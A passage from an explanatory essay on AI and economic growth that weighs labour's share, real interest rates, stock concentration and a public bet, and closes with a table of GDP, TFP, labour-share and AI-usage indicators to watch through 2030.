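The fall in labour's share is the most interesting of these results because it bears directly on the feedback loop. If all of the other 47% went to machines, fully automated research would make growth accelerate as long as β was below about 1.9, by the formula f/(1 − α) > β. The β of 3.1 measured for the whole economy is well above that limit, but the 1.7 in the illustration based on Fort and colleagues is below it. The true limit is lower than 1.9, because the 47% includes profits and rent, which can rise when companies face less competition.

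### What interest rates show

Investors also forecast growth whenever they lend money for a long time. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish explain the connection in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have little reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer them more. In the standard formula,

real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth of consumption

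where the real rate is the interest rate minus inflation, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Suppose impatience is 1% a year and γ is 1. If people expect 2% growth, the real rate is 3%, and if they expect 10%, it is 11%. If they expect ten years of 2% growth followed by twenty years of 10%, a thirty-year loan should pay a little over 8% a year above inflation.

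Fear of extinction would also raise real interest rates, because people have less reason to save for a future that may not come. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish therefore argue that low long-term real rates suggest investors expect neither an AI boom nor an AI catastrophe.

Interest rates today are nowhere near 8% above inflation. Markets expect the Federal Reserve to raise its main short-term rate to between 4.00% and 4.25% on 9 December, while prices rose by 3.8% in the year to October, according to Infokava's *Ринок праці США несподівано просів* (2026). That would leave the real short-term rate below half a percent. Long-term rates matter more for this argument, but they depend mostly on the short-term rates investors expect over the life of the loan. If investors expected explosive growth within a few years, rates would be higher than this.

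Neither high nor low interest rates clearly show whether people expect faster growth. Rates could rise even if nobody expected it. Furman points out that the AI boom is adding demand to an economy that already has full employment and high inflation, so the Federal Reserve raises rates to cool it. Companies borrowing to build data centres also push rates up.

Interest rates could also stay low even if a growth explosion were coming. Workers who expected AI to take their jobs would save more, which lowers rates. If most of the gains went to a few very rich people who already save most of their income, ordinary savers would have no reason to stop saving. Or investors might be wrong, as they have been about other technologies.

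Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since the launch of ChatGPT. This is evidence that investors expect higher profits at a few firms, but those profits don't require faster economic growth. A company can earn far more by taking a larger share of an economy that grows at 2%.

### The bet, and what to watch by 2030

Moll and Imas have bet money that US real GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. Growth exceeded that rate during the mobilisation for the Second World War, when factories put millions of idle people to work.

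The bet fairly tests claims that the economy will soon double every year, but it hardly tests milder ones. If growth were 12% a year from 2028 to 2033, Moll and Imas would win even though the economy had nearly doubled in six years and their argument against double-digit growth had failed. They would also win at almost any growth rate in Amodei's range of 10–15%.

Smaller thresholds over a shorter period would be more useful. The thresholds in the table are rough judgements, guided by the scenarios in Karger and colleagues' survey. The recent values for GDP and TFP are averages for 2021–25, and the forecasts are averages for 2026–30.

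| Sign | Recent value | Innovation stays tied to people | Slowest tasks hold growth back | Machines remove the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2% or less | 2–4% | above 5% and rising |
| US TFP growth per year | 1.0% | below 1% | 1–2% | above 2.5% and rising |
| Labour's share of output in 2030 | 53.0% | 51–55% | 51–55% | below 48% |
| Working hours that use generative AI in 2030 | 3.4% (2024) | below 10% | 10–25% | above 25% |

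Full automation would make the last row less useful because people would no longer do any of the work. The view that history allows another jump leads to much the same predictions as the last column, except that, on Hanson's reading, growth would eventually settle at a new, higher rate instead of continuing to rise.

A reading in the last column would be strong evidence, because US growth has not averaged more than 3.5% over any ten-year period since 1992–2001. A reading in any other column would be much weaker evidence. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth is barely distinguishable from 2% for decades even though it is accelerating, and factories take years to build even if machines can run them.

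Research should change sooner than GDP. If AI companies' computing power grew by less than 50% in a year, instead of tripling, and their models still improved as fast as before, AI reasoning would be replacing experiments. Outside computing, a useful threshold would be a doubling by 2030 in the share of new drugs that succeed in their first trials in patients.
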